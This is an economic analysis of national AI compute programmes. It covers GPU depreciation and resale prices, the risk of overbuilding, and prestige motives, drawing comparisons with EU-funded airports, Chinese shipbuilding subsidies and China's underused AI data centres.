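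Most of the investors who lost money on British railways and American fibre chose to take the risk. When a government pays for the overbuilding, its taxpayers bear the loss, and many of the users who gain may be abroad, just as foreign exporters gain from cheaper freight when a state subsidises ships. The historical argument is therefore a better reason to tolerate a private boom than to subsidise one.

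### How long a GPU lasts

Compute leaves a comparable legacy only if the equipment is still useful when demand arrives. A GPU's physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life ends when it earns less than it costs to run, or when a newer chip would earn more from the same space and power. Its accounting life is the period over which the owner writes off the purchase price.

GPUs seldom break. Google's cloud business retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight (Zeoli, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, 2026). *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyses GPU faults on Delta, an American research supercomputer, where technicians replaced about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s per year, though these rates are based on only six replacements in all. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from a training run by Meta, in which 16,384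 H100s had 220 faults in the chips or their memory in 54 days. That rate counts faults that interrupted the job, but most memory errors need only a restart rather than a replacement.

How long a chip remains worth running depends on the work it does. Epoch AI finds that developers trained frontier models on recent chip designs until a median of 3.9 years after release. Older chips then move to less demanding work. SiliconANGLE describes a chip spending two years on training, two on answering users' requests and two on work that can wait. Chips can stay in use for longer than that. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after their launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Zeoli puts the running cost of an A100 at about 40 cents an hour, including data centre space, and it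 still rents for at least two and a half times that.

Evidence on resale prices conflicts. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to eBay listings, *P*(*t*) = *P*₀e^(−(*t*/*τ*)^*β*), where *P*₀ is the launch price and *t* is the chip's age in months. For the V100, *τ* is 48.3 months and *β* is 2.43. A *β* above 1 means that the percentage of its value a chip loses each month grows as it ages. The curve puts a V100 at 18% of its launch price after five years and less than 1% after eight, by which time a $10,000 chip was selling for $60. The A100 kept 42% after five years, but by March 2026 the version with less memory had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900.

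Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* is much more optimistic, and reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its original value and the A100 has kept most of its value. Barkr, a company that tracks second-hand prices, found that the same models sold for 18% more in March 2026 than in July 2024. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different versions of the A100, since Cao and colleagues also list one at $5,800.

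Old chips held their value better in 2026 than sceptics had expected. In December 2025 Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that there were too few second-hand buyers for the chips that large companies would discard. It added that newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so an owner short of power would earn more by replacing old ones. But owners can do this only if new chips are available, and in 2026 they were scarce. In a glut, new chips would be plentiful and old ones could lose their value quickly, so 2026 prices are a poor guide to what old chips would be worth after overbuilding.

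The accounting dispute is partly about timing. The investor Michael Burry estimated in November 2025 that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because they overestimate how long chips last (Fortune, 2025). Zeoli thinks six years is a fair estimate of a chip's life but objects to charging the same depreciation every year. In his example, an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and will earn about $12,000 a year from its fourth. The owner charges $6,667 in depreciation every year, so early profits look high.

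Most chips in an overbuilt industry are new, so its reported profits would fall when construction slowed, even if every customer stayed. Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 31% of the cash earned by a stock of chips growing by 50% a year, and 40% if the stock stops growing.

### What a glut of data centres would leave

Cao and colleagues also tested discarded chips by building a cluster of 128 used V100s and running it for a year. By March 2026 such a cluster cost about $22,000, compared with $600,000 for a new system with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. On a small model, their figures imply that the old cluster processes about 12 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per second for each dollar of equipment as the B200 system. On a model about nine times larger, the advantage almost disappears, and it would take roughly 3,000 V100s to match one B200 system.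 With electricity from an average grid, the old chips cause about 4 times the carbon emissions per token on the small model and over 40 times on the large one. A surplus of old chips would help universities and small firms that have cheap, clean power and modest needs, but it would not let them catch up with frontier developers.

Technical progress made fibre already in the ground more useful, because new equipment at each end of an old cable raises its capacity. Better software can also speed up an old GPU, but each new generation of chips makes it less competitive. If demand arrives seven years late, the cable still works as well as it did when new, but a seven-year-old V100 was worth about 2% of its launch price.

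The longest-lasting parts of a data centre make up the smaller share of its cost. Of every $100 invested, about $80 goes on computing equipment and $20 on the building, power and cooling. The Carnegie analysis writes off that $20 over 15 years, so if the chips last six years, about $12 of the original $100 is left when they reach the end of their life. Railway companies, by contrast, put most of their money into land, earthworks, bridges and track. Power lines and substations can last 40 years or more, and factories or electric vehicles can use them if the data centre closes, provided that the site is near other customers. A government that pays for grid connections rather than GPUs is therefore buying the assets that last longest instead of those that lose value fastest.

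Chips age quickly, so a surplus would not last for decades as it has in steel. For the same reason, a country that builds ahead of demand cannot simply wait for demand to catch up, and a country that keeps a security reserve must replace its chips every few years.

Knowledge may outlast the hardware, because a trained model does not wear out and costs almost nothing to copy. But models soon lose their customers. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from rivals. The capability that an AI company carries into its next models loses value more slowly, by about 40% to 50% a year, but that is still faster than companies write off servers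 in their accounts.

### Whether demand will keep up

Despite today's shortage, the data centres now under construction may lack customers. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion from it in that time. They also point to companies restricting employees' use of AI and switching to cheaper models, and doubt that the recent growth in use will last.

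Gartner's comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, because equipment bought in 2030 will earn most of its revenue later. If companies spend the $7 trillion evenly over the five years from 2026, with 80% going on chips that last six years and the rest on buildings that last 15, depreciation will total about $3.1 trillion by the end of 2030. Revenue of $3.6 trillion would cover that but leave little for electricity, staff and interest. The position in early 2026 was similar. Blockworks cites an analysis by Azeem Azhar, a technology writer, in which AI compute outside China earned $25 billion in the first quarter against $21 billion of depreciation. On these figures, the industry can just about pay for its equipment, and a small shortfall in demand would mean losses.

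Those who expect demand to keep up with capacity point to falling prices. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, which makes more uses worth paying for. Sales on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. Revenue there grew about twelvefold a year, so total spending rose even as the price per token fell. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and its revenue grew faster than that of the largest developers. But its token volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products.

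Falling costs can also reduce the need for chips. If the whole 70% fall came from using less computing for each task, use would have to grow 3.3-fold every year to keep the same chips busy, and faster to fill new ones. Use on OpenRouter has grown much faster than that, but growth has to continue for as long as the equipment lasts. Noetra expects to open in June 2028, so if its chips last six years, it will need users for them until mid-2034.

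## The argument that national compute is bought for prestige

Noetra has a declared purpose, which is to build a model for robots. Critics of other national programmes say that governments buy chips without deciding what to do with them, because a large data centre is easy to show off and other countries are building them. The World Economic Forum (2026) complains that countries seeking control over their own AI often end up merely competing to build fastest.

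Announcements are more common than large budgets. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists 185 government-backed projects as of June 2026, 59% of them for infrastructure. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. But the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, and outside the ten largest spenders a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. The investment figures are rough because the index combines planned and actual spending.

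### Four uses for a national buildout

The AI policy analyst Leicht argues in *Datacenter Delusions*, a 2025 essay, that a country should decide what its compute is for before buying it, because different uses need different chips and buildings. The essay describes four thresholds that a middle power (a sizeable economy other than the United States or China) might aim for.

The lowest is specialised inference, which means running models domestically for work that cannot go abroad. The data may be confidential, an interruption may be dangerous (as in running a power grid), or a factory machine may need an answer faster than a distant data centre can send it. A government aiming for this would estimate how much of this work the country has and spend heavily on protecting the sites from spies and saboteurs.

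General inference means serving all of a country's AI use from domestic data centres. This protects the country from a sudden cut-off, but many rich countries have expensive electricity, so the state would have to subsidise the price or require customers to buy domestically. The country would still need to import new chips and models.

Narrow training means building specialised models, for example on military or industrial data. It may need only a small number of the newest chips, whereas general inference can use older ones. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute and some of the world's best researchers. Leicht thinks it is the only one of the four aims that justifies buying every chip available, and he doubts that middle powers are seriously attempting it.

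Most of the projects Leicht looked at planned to install the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 H100 chips within two years. Few had special provisions for security or plans for ambitious training, and none had a convincing estimate of demand. He called this position "No Man's Land". Such projects would also give a country little weight in the world market, since each amounts to between 0.5% and 2.5% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. By comparison, a major oil power controls around 5% of world oil production. Leicht thought the UAE might reach 5% to 10% of world compute, and that the EU's gigafactories and France's projects together might reach 2%.

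South Korea shows how little compute a national model can need. According to CNAS, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained a Korean-language model with 519 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in about 73 days, using at most 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips. That is 0.6% of the 250,000 chips in the country's wider programme. The rest need a different justification, such as serving customers or training much larger models.

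The EU's gigafactories fit Leicht's criticism best. The European Commission proposed them for training and running frontier models, with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents at each site. Sieker (2025) points out in *Built for Purpose?* that only leading AI developers have work on that scale, and that Europe's only one is the French company Mistral. But Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reports that Mistral is investing $1.2 billion in a data centre in Sweden instead of waiting for a gigafactory. In late 2025 Julia Hess of Interface, the think tank that co-published Sieker's brief, told Science|Business that the frontier goal was no longer really under consideration in the short term. The EU still went ahead, and raised the number of sites from five to seven.

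A change of purpose affects where the chips should be. CEPS (2025), a think tank in Brussels, warns that remote sites suitable for training may be badly placed for inference. Sieker would fill the gigafactories with many smaller users, including companies, start-ups and universities, and attract them with software and technical support. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Techzine that European industry wants computing that foreign governments cannot interfere with. Consortia had informally proposed 60 sites in 16 countries, which shows interest in building gigafactories but doesn't measure demand for using them.

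### Renting out compute as a business

One reader of Leicht's essay asked what was wrong with a country investing in data centres simply because it expects to rent them out at a profit. The reader thought this had worked well in recent years and saw a strong case that demand would remain high. Leicht replied that governments mostly justify these projects by sovereignty, with rental income as a fallback, and he doubted that the income would materialise. Middle powers would compete with the United States, which builds on a larger scale, and with Gulf states that have cheap energy and few planning obstacles. They could make money only if compute were so scarce that customers would rent even inefficient sites, and then they would have to outbid better-placed buyers for chips.

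So far the reader has been closer to the truth about demand, since compute was scarce throughout 2026 and rents rose. But Noetra's overrun supports Leicht's other point, because the shortage that makes it possible to rent out an expensive site also raises the cost of equipping it.

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank paper, models which of 85 countries could export compute. Each country has a production cost, based on its electricity, hardware and buildings, and a limit on how much it can produce. Selling abroad adds two costs. Distance slows the service, and the model represents this as losing part of each shipment in transit. Buyers who distrust the exporter's government or laws also demand a discount, which the paper calls a sovereignty premium.

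As in the Carnegie paper's model, hardware makes up most of the cost of compute (about 90% here), so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. If an exporter can produce for $1.00 what costs a foreign buyer $1.15 at home, a 15% penalty for distrust removes the whole advantage. In the model, distrust among buyers in rich countries eliminates nearly all the export potential of the cheapest developing countries. Expensive capital can do as much damage. A local operator that pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a large American cloud company spends about $0.29 more per GPU-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers.

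Actual investment fits this pattern. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model but has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Malaysia, India and Brazil attract far more money despite average costs. Other factors, such as the size of the home market, could also explain this.

Lokshin's results weaken part of Leicht's case. If production costs differ by at most a fifth, computing in Germany or South Korea is not prohibitively expensive. The distrust that keeps Kyrgyz compute out of Europe also protects European data centres from Gulf competition. A middle power may therefore be able to run a sound business serving its own hospitals, banks and ministries. It has much less chance of exporting compute, particularly if it is poor.

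### Why governments might choose a wasteful project

Positional goods are valuable partly because others have less of them. Veblen goods, a related idea, are goods that people want more of when the price rises, because the expense itself impresses others. Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* applies this idea to governments. Its examples include space programmes, weapons that a country cannot maintain and foreign aid that does little for its recipients. Cheaper substitutes are available, but they do not confer the same status.

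Some AI goals are openly about standing relative to other countries. South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers, and the EU wants to close the gap with the United States and China, according to Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). A government with such a goal may build more when other countries do, even if its hospitals and companies need no more compute than before. But rank can also matter for practical reasons, since a country that falls behind in AI may be weaker in war or trade.

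In *White Elephants*, Robinson and Torvik (2017) instead use domestic politics to explain why governments build projects that cost society more than they return. They wanted to explain cases such as Zambia's state factories, which the government placed far from their customers, in one instance after a study found that the plant would be uneconomic. In their model, politicians cannot be trusted to keep a promise of cash to their supporters after an election, but they can build something that only those politicians would want to keep open.

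Suppose the incumbent spends $30 million on a factory in the region that supports the governing party. Running it brings in $90 million and costs $100 million in wages, while the workers could earn only $80 million elsewhere. Running the factory gains society $10 million, which does not repay the $30 million spent building it. The incumbent values each dollar the workers gain at 60 cents, so their $20 million gain counts for $12 million, more than the treasury's $10 million loss, and the factory stays open. The challenger cares only about the treasury's loss and would close it. The workers therefore gain $20 million if the incumbent wins. Had the factory brought in $110 million, the challenger would also have kept it open, so building it would have won the incumbent no votes.

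This fits compute less well than it fits factories, because a finished data centre employs few people. The political value of compute is more likely to come from free computing time for universities and start-ups, or from the announcement itself. The model also implies that a new government will abandon its predecessor's white elephants. In Britain, the Conservatives announced £900 million in 2023 for a very large supercomputer and other AI computing, and the Labour government cancelled the supercomputer in the summer of 2024. Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, blamed political whim. But in June 2025 Labour promised up to £750 million for a new machine in Edinburgh. It would probably not have done so if only the Conservatives' supporters stood to gain.

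White elephants can also result from ignorance of demand. *The Simple Economics of White Elephants* (Ganuza and Llobet, 2020) shows that companies which build and run public facilities under contract may have too little reason to investigate demand before building. Suppose a project is equally likely to earn $100 million or lose $40 million. Finding out in advance is worth $20 million on average, because half the time it avoids the $40 million loss. If the contract limits the company's loss to $10 million, finding out is worth only $5 million to the company, and it will build without a study if one costs more than that.

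The gigafactory contracts limit losses in a similar way. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, but does not pay for construction. Member states must at least match what the EU spends, so public buyers could guarantee about a third of the equipment cost. The tender partly offsets this by requiring bidders to show evidence of customers, though letters of intent count as well as signed contracts.

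### What auditors found at 20 airports

Airports are the best-documented case of governments building public facilities that few people used. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-funded airport infrastructures* (2014) covers eight airports in Spain, five in Italy, three in Greece and two each in Poland and Estonia. The EU had given these 20 airports €666 million in the budget periods from 2000 to 2013, and the auditors checked projects that had received €460 million of it.

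They found that €129 million, or 28%, had gone to projects that nobody needed, and that €255 million, or 55%, had paid for facilities that were too large. These categories overlap. They also found that €38 million had gone to facilities that nobody was using, including two empty cargo buildings in Thessaloniki.

| Airport | Investment | Expected use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba, Spain | Longer runway, over €70 million | 179,000 passengers in 2013 | 6,955 |
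| Crotone, Italy | Terminal expansion | 306,000 passengers in 2013 | 28,892 |
| Fuerteventura, Spain | Terminal almost three times as large | 7.5 million passengers by 2015 | 4.3 million in 2013 |
| La Palma, Spain | Room for 30 take-offs and landings an hour, up from 12 | No figure given | 13 in the busiest hour |

Twelve of the 20 airports had forecast far too many passengers. On average, the auditors expected the investments to attract 36% fewer additional passengers than planned over 20 years. Six airports did better than forecast, including Gdansk in Poland, where traffic grew by 66% between 2007 and 2013.

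Only Catania, Naples, Tallinn and Gdansk made regular profits. Seven airports had some prospect of breaking even and another seven made large losses. Smaller airports did much worse, because a runway and a fire crew cost much the same however few people fly. Airports with more than 1.5 million passengers a year earned about €1 per passenger, those with between 100,000 and 1.5 million lost €7, and those with fewer than 100,000 lost €130. Kastoria, in northern Greece, took in €176,000 over eight years and cost €7.7 million to keep open. Its owners spent €16.5 million extending the runway for a type of aircraft that had never used it.

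Airports also planned without considering nearby airports. At 13 of the 18 airports whose passengers could drive to another one, more than three-quarters of the people within two hours had a choice of airports. Catania and Comiso, both in Sicily, counted many of the same people as future customers. Poland was the only one of the five countries that had a national airport plan when it made its main investments.

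The European Court of Auditors included every mainland airport with a very large project in its sample and picked others because they looked risky, so its percentages do not describe all European airports. The auditors discounted the financial crisis as an explanation because European air traffic grew by 6% between 2007 and 2013. But seven of the eight Spanish airports lost passengers in those years, and Spain's recession must explain some of that. It does not explain the government's decision in 2008 to extend the runway at Córdoba without a new study, when its own plan had found in 2001 that the runway was long enough. The European Commission's *Replies of the Commission to the Special Report* (2014) accepted that some of the spending had been ineffective.

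### Ciudad Real and Singapore

Ciudad Real airport, Spain's most notorious failure, was not in the sample. It opened in 2008, about 200 kilometres south of Madrid, at a cost of around €1 billion and with a runway long enough for the largest airliners. Its promoters called it Spain's first private international airport, but much of the money came from a regional savings bank with close ties to local politicians. The Bank of Spain had to take over the savings bank in 2009. The airport could handle more than two million passengers a year but never had as many as 60,000. The company that owned it went bankrupt in 2010, the last airline left in 2011 and the airport closed in April 2012. A buyer paid €56 million for it in 2016, and it has since reopened, mainly for parking and repairing aircraft.

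Singapore's Changi airport was also a large government bet. In 1975 the state decided to build a new airport, partly on land reclaimed from the sea, instead of adding a runway at Paya Lebar, the existing airport. Passenger numbers at Paya Lebar had more than doubled since 1970, to about 4 million. Changi opened in 1981 and handled about 8 million passengers in its first full year and 68 million in 2019. Singapore also had a state-owned airline that would be based at Changi, while Ciudad Real's airport had no airline that depended on it and was two hours from a much larger airport.

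Both governments surely wanted an impressive airport, so ambition does not distinguish the success from the failure. Singapore had a customer before it built its airport. The equivalent for a gigafactory is what Sieker calls an anchor customer, a large user that commits to much of the capacity from the start.

### How to recognise a prestige project

Officials rarely admit to buying compute for prestige, and governments fund most programmes for several reasons. A programme's terms are better evidence of those reasons than its announcement, because a government that wants profit or security will choose different terms from one that mainly wants to own something large.

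| | Profit | Security | Prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for utilisation | High, since idle chips lose money | Possibly low, with a plan for using the reserve in a crisis | None, or a target for the number of chips |
| Users | Signed contracts before construction | Named agencies, or secret ones that an auditor can check | Unknown until after opening |
| Sharing a foreign or joint facility | Yes, if it is cheaper | Yes, if an ally guarantees access | No, because the country would not own it |
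| Response when a neighbour builds more | Builds less, since rents may fall | Little change, unless the neighbour is a rival | Builds more |

None of these signs is conclusive. A defence ministry has good reasons to hide its workload, and a government may refuse to share because it distrusts its neighbours. An operator can also easily inflate utilisation by giving computing time away. A useful check is how much of their own money the intended users are spending. Noetra's 44 companies have put in very little compared with the state, so they have risked little on their own forecasts.

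A project at the University of Cape Town does well on publishing user numbers. It has a grant of about $4.2 million, and CNAS lists its targets as about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third, from at least five institutions. Britain's AI plan does well on sharing. According to Chatham House, the plan counts computing capacity held abroad by foreign partners as one of three kinds the country can draw on.

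The prestige argument fits the gigafactories less well under the 2026 tender than it did when the Commission first proposed them. Bidders must show who will use the chips, and Open Future notes that large foreign cloud companies may be among the main customers, which a government concerned only with appearances might not allow. But the sites must be in the EU, and an EU-controlled organisation must coordinate each one. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) lists Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain as backers of the largest sites. CEPS would rather put gigafactories wherever clean power is cheapest, so a useful test of the prestige argument will be whether countries without a site still help to pay. The first selections are due in early 2027.

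Some machines that governments present as national AI projects may be well used by people outside AI. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, observes in the notes *Sovereign AI* that universities often run these machines and that their designs are meant for scientific simulation. In that case the AI label is partly for show, but climate scientists and physicists may keep the machines busy.

### Local waste or a world price war

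An empty airport does little harm outside its region. Córdoba's runway cannot serve passengers in Warsaw, so it does not lower airport charges there. It can take airlines only from airports within a couple of hours' drive, but subsidised competition between nearby airports can be serious enough that the EU's state aid rules discourage it.

Most small national clusters are likely to fail in the same way. A cluster open only to local researchers cannot undercut providers abroad, and one open to foreigners will attract few of them if buyers are as distrustful as Lokshin assumes. At worst, free computing time takes customers from private providers in the same country. The losses should also be smaller than at a small airport, because a half-size cluster needs only half as many chips, which are most of the cost, while a half-size airport still needs a whole runway. Chips also age quickly, so a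 government soon has to decide again whether to continue.

The comparison with airports fails if governments let the owners of idle clusters rent them to foreign customers. An owner with no other customers gains from any rent above running cost, even if it is far below full cost. If ten countries each built 300,000 H100 equivalents and rented them all out this way, they would add 3 million to the world market. That is 15% of the stock that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, or 5% if the stock triples before the clusters open. A 15% addition could lower rents noticeably in a weak market, even though each country would have added only 1.5%.

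Countries that export compute on a large scale resemble steel producers from the start. The UAE has capacity for both domestic use and export. A cluster of more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi serves the government and regulated industries, and keeps their data in the emirate. If that cluster stands idle, Abu Dhabi bears the cost. But Leicht expects the UAE to sell much of its other compute abroad, and without those customers it will have millions of chips to rent out at whatever price it can get.

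## Whether subsidies leave capacity idle: shipyards and China's AI data centres

Private companies can misjudge demand and build data centres that stand empty even without a subsidy. To show that a subsidy was responsible, an economist has to estimate how much firms would have built without it. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) does this for Chinese shipbuilding, which the government began to support heavily in 2006. Nobody has done the same for AI data centres. China is the closest case, because its local governments have supported hundreds of them, many of which have few customers.

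### Inferring subsidies from what shipyards did

China does not publish how much it gave its shipyards, and much of the help came as cheap steel, land and loans. The three economists inferred the amount from the yards' behaviour. They had quarterly data on orders at 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards from 1998 to early 2014, and information on the Chinese yards' equipment, location and ownership.

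A yard that wants the highest profit takes orders until one more ton of ship brings in only as much as it costs to build:

*P* + *q*(∂*P*/∂*q*) = *MC*(*q*, *s*, *ω*)

Here *P* is the price per ton, *q* is the yard's orders and *MC* is the cost of the last ton. That cost depends on *q*, on known conditions *s* (such as the yard's equipment and the price of steel) and on a random shock *ω*. The second term on the left is the revenue a yard loses because its own sales push the price down. This loss is small in this industry. Prices and orders are known, so the equation gives the cost. Suppose a yard used to take 50,000 tons of orders at 15,000 yuan a ton, and after 2006 takes the same orders at 12,900, with the same equipment and steel price. Its cost must have fallen by 2,100 yuan a ton, and the economists treat the fall as a subsidy. They estimated a subsidy of 2,100 yuan a ton for 2006 to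 2008, or 14% to 18% of the average price, and 1,220 yuan from 2009.

They applied the same reasoning to investment and entry. Existing yards bought as much equipment as they would have if the state had paid 27% of the price in 2006–08 and 46% from 2009. The number of new yards could be explained only if the state had covered 51% to 64% of the cost of starting one, depending on the province. They used these estimates to simulate the industry from 2006 to 2050, with and without each kind of support.

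The method counts anything else that cut Chinese costs after 2006 as a subsidy. The production estimate is robust, changing little when the economists compare China with Japan and South Korea or leave out the newest yards. The entry estimate is less secure, because the method cannot distinguish founders who were too optimistic about ship prices from founders with subsidised land. The entry estimate also includes simpler licensing, which costs the treasury nothing, though the economists find that this makes little difference to their conclusions.

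### What 624 billion yuan bought

State support for Chinese shipbuilding between 2006 and 2013 came to 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), nearly half of the industry's revenue in those years. Of this, 431 billion yuan went to new yards, 156 billion to production and 37 billion to investment.

| China, 2006–13 | With subsidies | Simulated without |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, billion yuan | 80 | 33 |
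| New yards | 143 | 64 |
| Yards that closed | 38 | 43 |

China's shipbuilding subsidies raised investment by about 140% and entry by about 120%. They also raised China's share of the world market by more than 40%, but 70% of the extra output replaced ships that yards in Japan and South Korea would have built. Chinese yards gained only 18 yuan in lifetime profits for every 100 yuan of support.

Ship prices collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis. According to the study, Chinese yards would have produced 19% more per unit of equipment between 2009 and 2013 without the subsidies. The subsidies therefore made idleness noticeably worse, but they were not its main cause. Yards that existed before 2005 were idle 56% of the time, compared with 74% for newer ones. Orders for ships are large and infrequent even in good years, and the slump made them rarer.

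### Why the type and timing of support mattered

The economists also simulated each kind of support separately. The last three rows of the table assume steady demand, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Support | Extra lifetime profit per 100 yuan |
|---|---|
| All three kinds together | 18 |
| Entry only | 32 |
| Production only | 50 |
| Investment only | 74 |
| Production and investment, during the 2006–08 boom | 38 |
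| Production and investment, during the 2009–13 slump | 70 |
| After 2013, for all yards | 37 |
| After 2013, for the 56 most profitable yards | 71 |
| Permanent | 47 |
| Temporary | 55 |
| Temporary, for the most productive yards | 75 |

Entry subsidies did worst because they attracted small, high-cost yards that would not have opened without help. Only 49% of the entry money went to yards that were more efficient than the median, compared with 82% of the production subsidies, because a yard has to win orders to collect those. Production and investment subsidies also helped yards to grow, which lowered their costs. Combining all three was worse than any one alone, because the other subsidies kept the weak new yards in business. Each yard paid about 15 million yuan a quarter for managers, land and maintenance even when it built nothing, and many owners paid this for years, hoping business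 would improve.

Subsidising shipyards in a boom is wasteful because they are already nearly full and can expand only by using expensive labour and equipment. High prices also attract inefficient newcomers. In a slump, the docks and workers are already available, and the yards still operating tend to be more efficient. But China spent 90% of the subsidy money during the boom. Governments buying AI chips in 2026, as Japan is with Noetra, are also buying in a boom.

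These returns count only the profits of Chinese yards, though. A subsidy in a slump may be better value for the country that pays it, but it takes scarce orders from foreign yards and prolongs a world surplus.

China stopped approving new yards in 2009, and in 2013 it decided to concentrate support on a "White List" of yards that met an official standard. Concentrating support made sense, because support for the best yards returned almost twice as much as support for all of them. But the government chose badly. Of the 56 listed yards that Barwick and colleagues could match to their data, only 31 were among the 56 they expected to be most profitable. State-owned firms made up 65% of the official list and 55% of the researchers' list. A government that picks which data centres to keep could make the same mistake.

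The main benefit of the policy fell outside shipbuilding. More ships lowered freight rates by 6.1% for bulk cargo such as grain and ore, and by 2% for containers. By a rough calculation, this raised China's trade by about 5%, or $144 billion a year, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024) caution in *Industrial Policy*, a summary for general readers, that more trade does not translate directly into economic well-being. If extra profits recovered 18% of the subsidies, China would have had to gain about 6 cents from each additional dollar of trade to recover the rest, which is not implausible. Cheap compute could bring similar gains to companies that use AI, but only if the capacity is used.

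### How China's local governments overbuilt

In early 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a plan to move computing from the crowded coast to inland provinces with spare wind and solar power. Solar electricity can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, compared with up to 0.43 in parts of the east, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. Local governments competed to attract data centres by offering subsidies, cheap rent, tax relief and housing. Shaanxi, which Beijing had not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres in the hope of being chosen later.

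The success of ChatGPT turned this into an AI boom. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, of which at least 150 were running by the end of 2024. Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a computing centre for 1.5 billion yuan, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. Huxiu also cites a count of cities' development plans for 2026 to 2030 in which 119 name AI as a priority. China has 293 cities of this rank. Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) describes towns and counties still competing for data centres in July 2026 and sometimes winning them from major cities.

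Huxiu blames the idle capacity on the way superiors judge local officials. Officials have targets for money invested, racks installed and theoretical computing power, and they can meet them without a single customer. Shipbuilding had similar output targets, which often affected officials' promotions. The two industries also received similar support. Cheap land and quick approval make it easier to open a data centre but don't keep it busy. The shipyard results suggest that such support will attract small, weak operators, and many of China's idle centres are small and far from customers.

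### How much of the capacity is idle

The best-known estimate is that 80% of the capacity is unused. It comes from two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, cited by MIT Technology Review in March 2025. They reported that up to 80% of *newly built* computing resources were unused, but this was soon after the boom, when many centres had only just opened. By mid-2026 the claim had broadened, and a JPMorgan report, *Beyond the Benchmarks*, mentioned an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centres might be idle. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objects that this figure combines AI centres with ordinary web hosting, cloud computing and scientific supercomputers. The 80% estimate is therefore poor evidence about China's AI capacity in 2026.

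More recent estimates are higher but still low. Huxiu reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, counted 3.8 billion hours of available AI chip time in 2025, of which 1.4 billion, or 36.8%, were used. The research arm of Inspur, which makes servers, puts average use at about 30%. Beijing's target for data centres is at least 60%. More than 500 AI computing centres were operating by June 2026, and developers were building or planning nearly 400 more.

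The institute's count cannot cover all of China's AI chips. About 434,000 chips running without a break for a year would supply 3.8 billion hours, while Huxiu estimates that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year. The count probably leaves out most of the chips that large technology companies run for themselves, which are much busier. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that hardly any chip in the company's cloud was idle. If the count does leave out these chips, average use nationwide is well above 37%, and the low figures mainly describe the centres that local governments and smaller companies built.

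Some of those centres are in serious trouble. Guancha cites a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* on a centre with room for 1,000 chips in a western city. Operators had filled less than half its racks, and the installed servers were in use less than 30% of the time, so less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use. Running the centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year, which is at least 22 yuan (more than $3) for each hour of chip time used, excluding the price of the chips.

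### Why advanced chips are short while other chips stand idle

Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that China is short of advanced computing capacity while its older and mid-range chips are little used. She attributes the low use to incompatible software, weak coordination between suppliers and customers, and poor scheduling. Most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips, so a company that moves to a Chinese chip may have to rewrite and retest its software. Several incompatible Chinese designs compete, so work done for one may not help with another.

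Scattered county centres also cannot supply the closely connected chips that training needs, however many chips they have in total. Even within one building, 1,000 badly connected chips may do less useful work than 200 well-connected ones, according to Guancha. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity for the same work.

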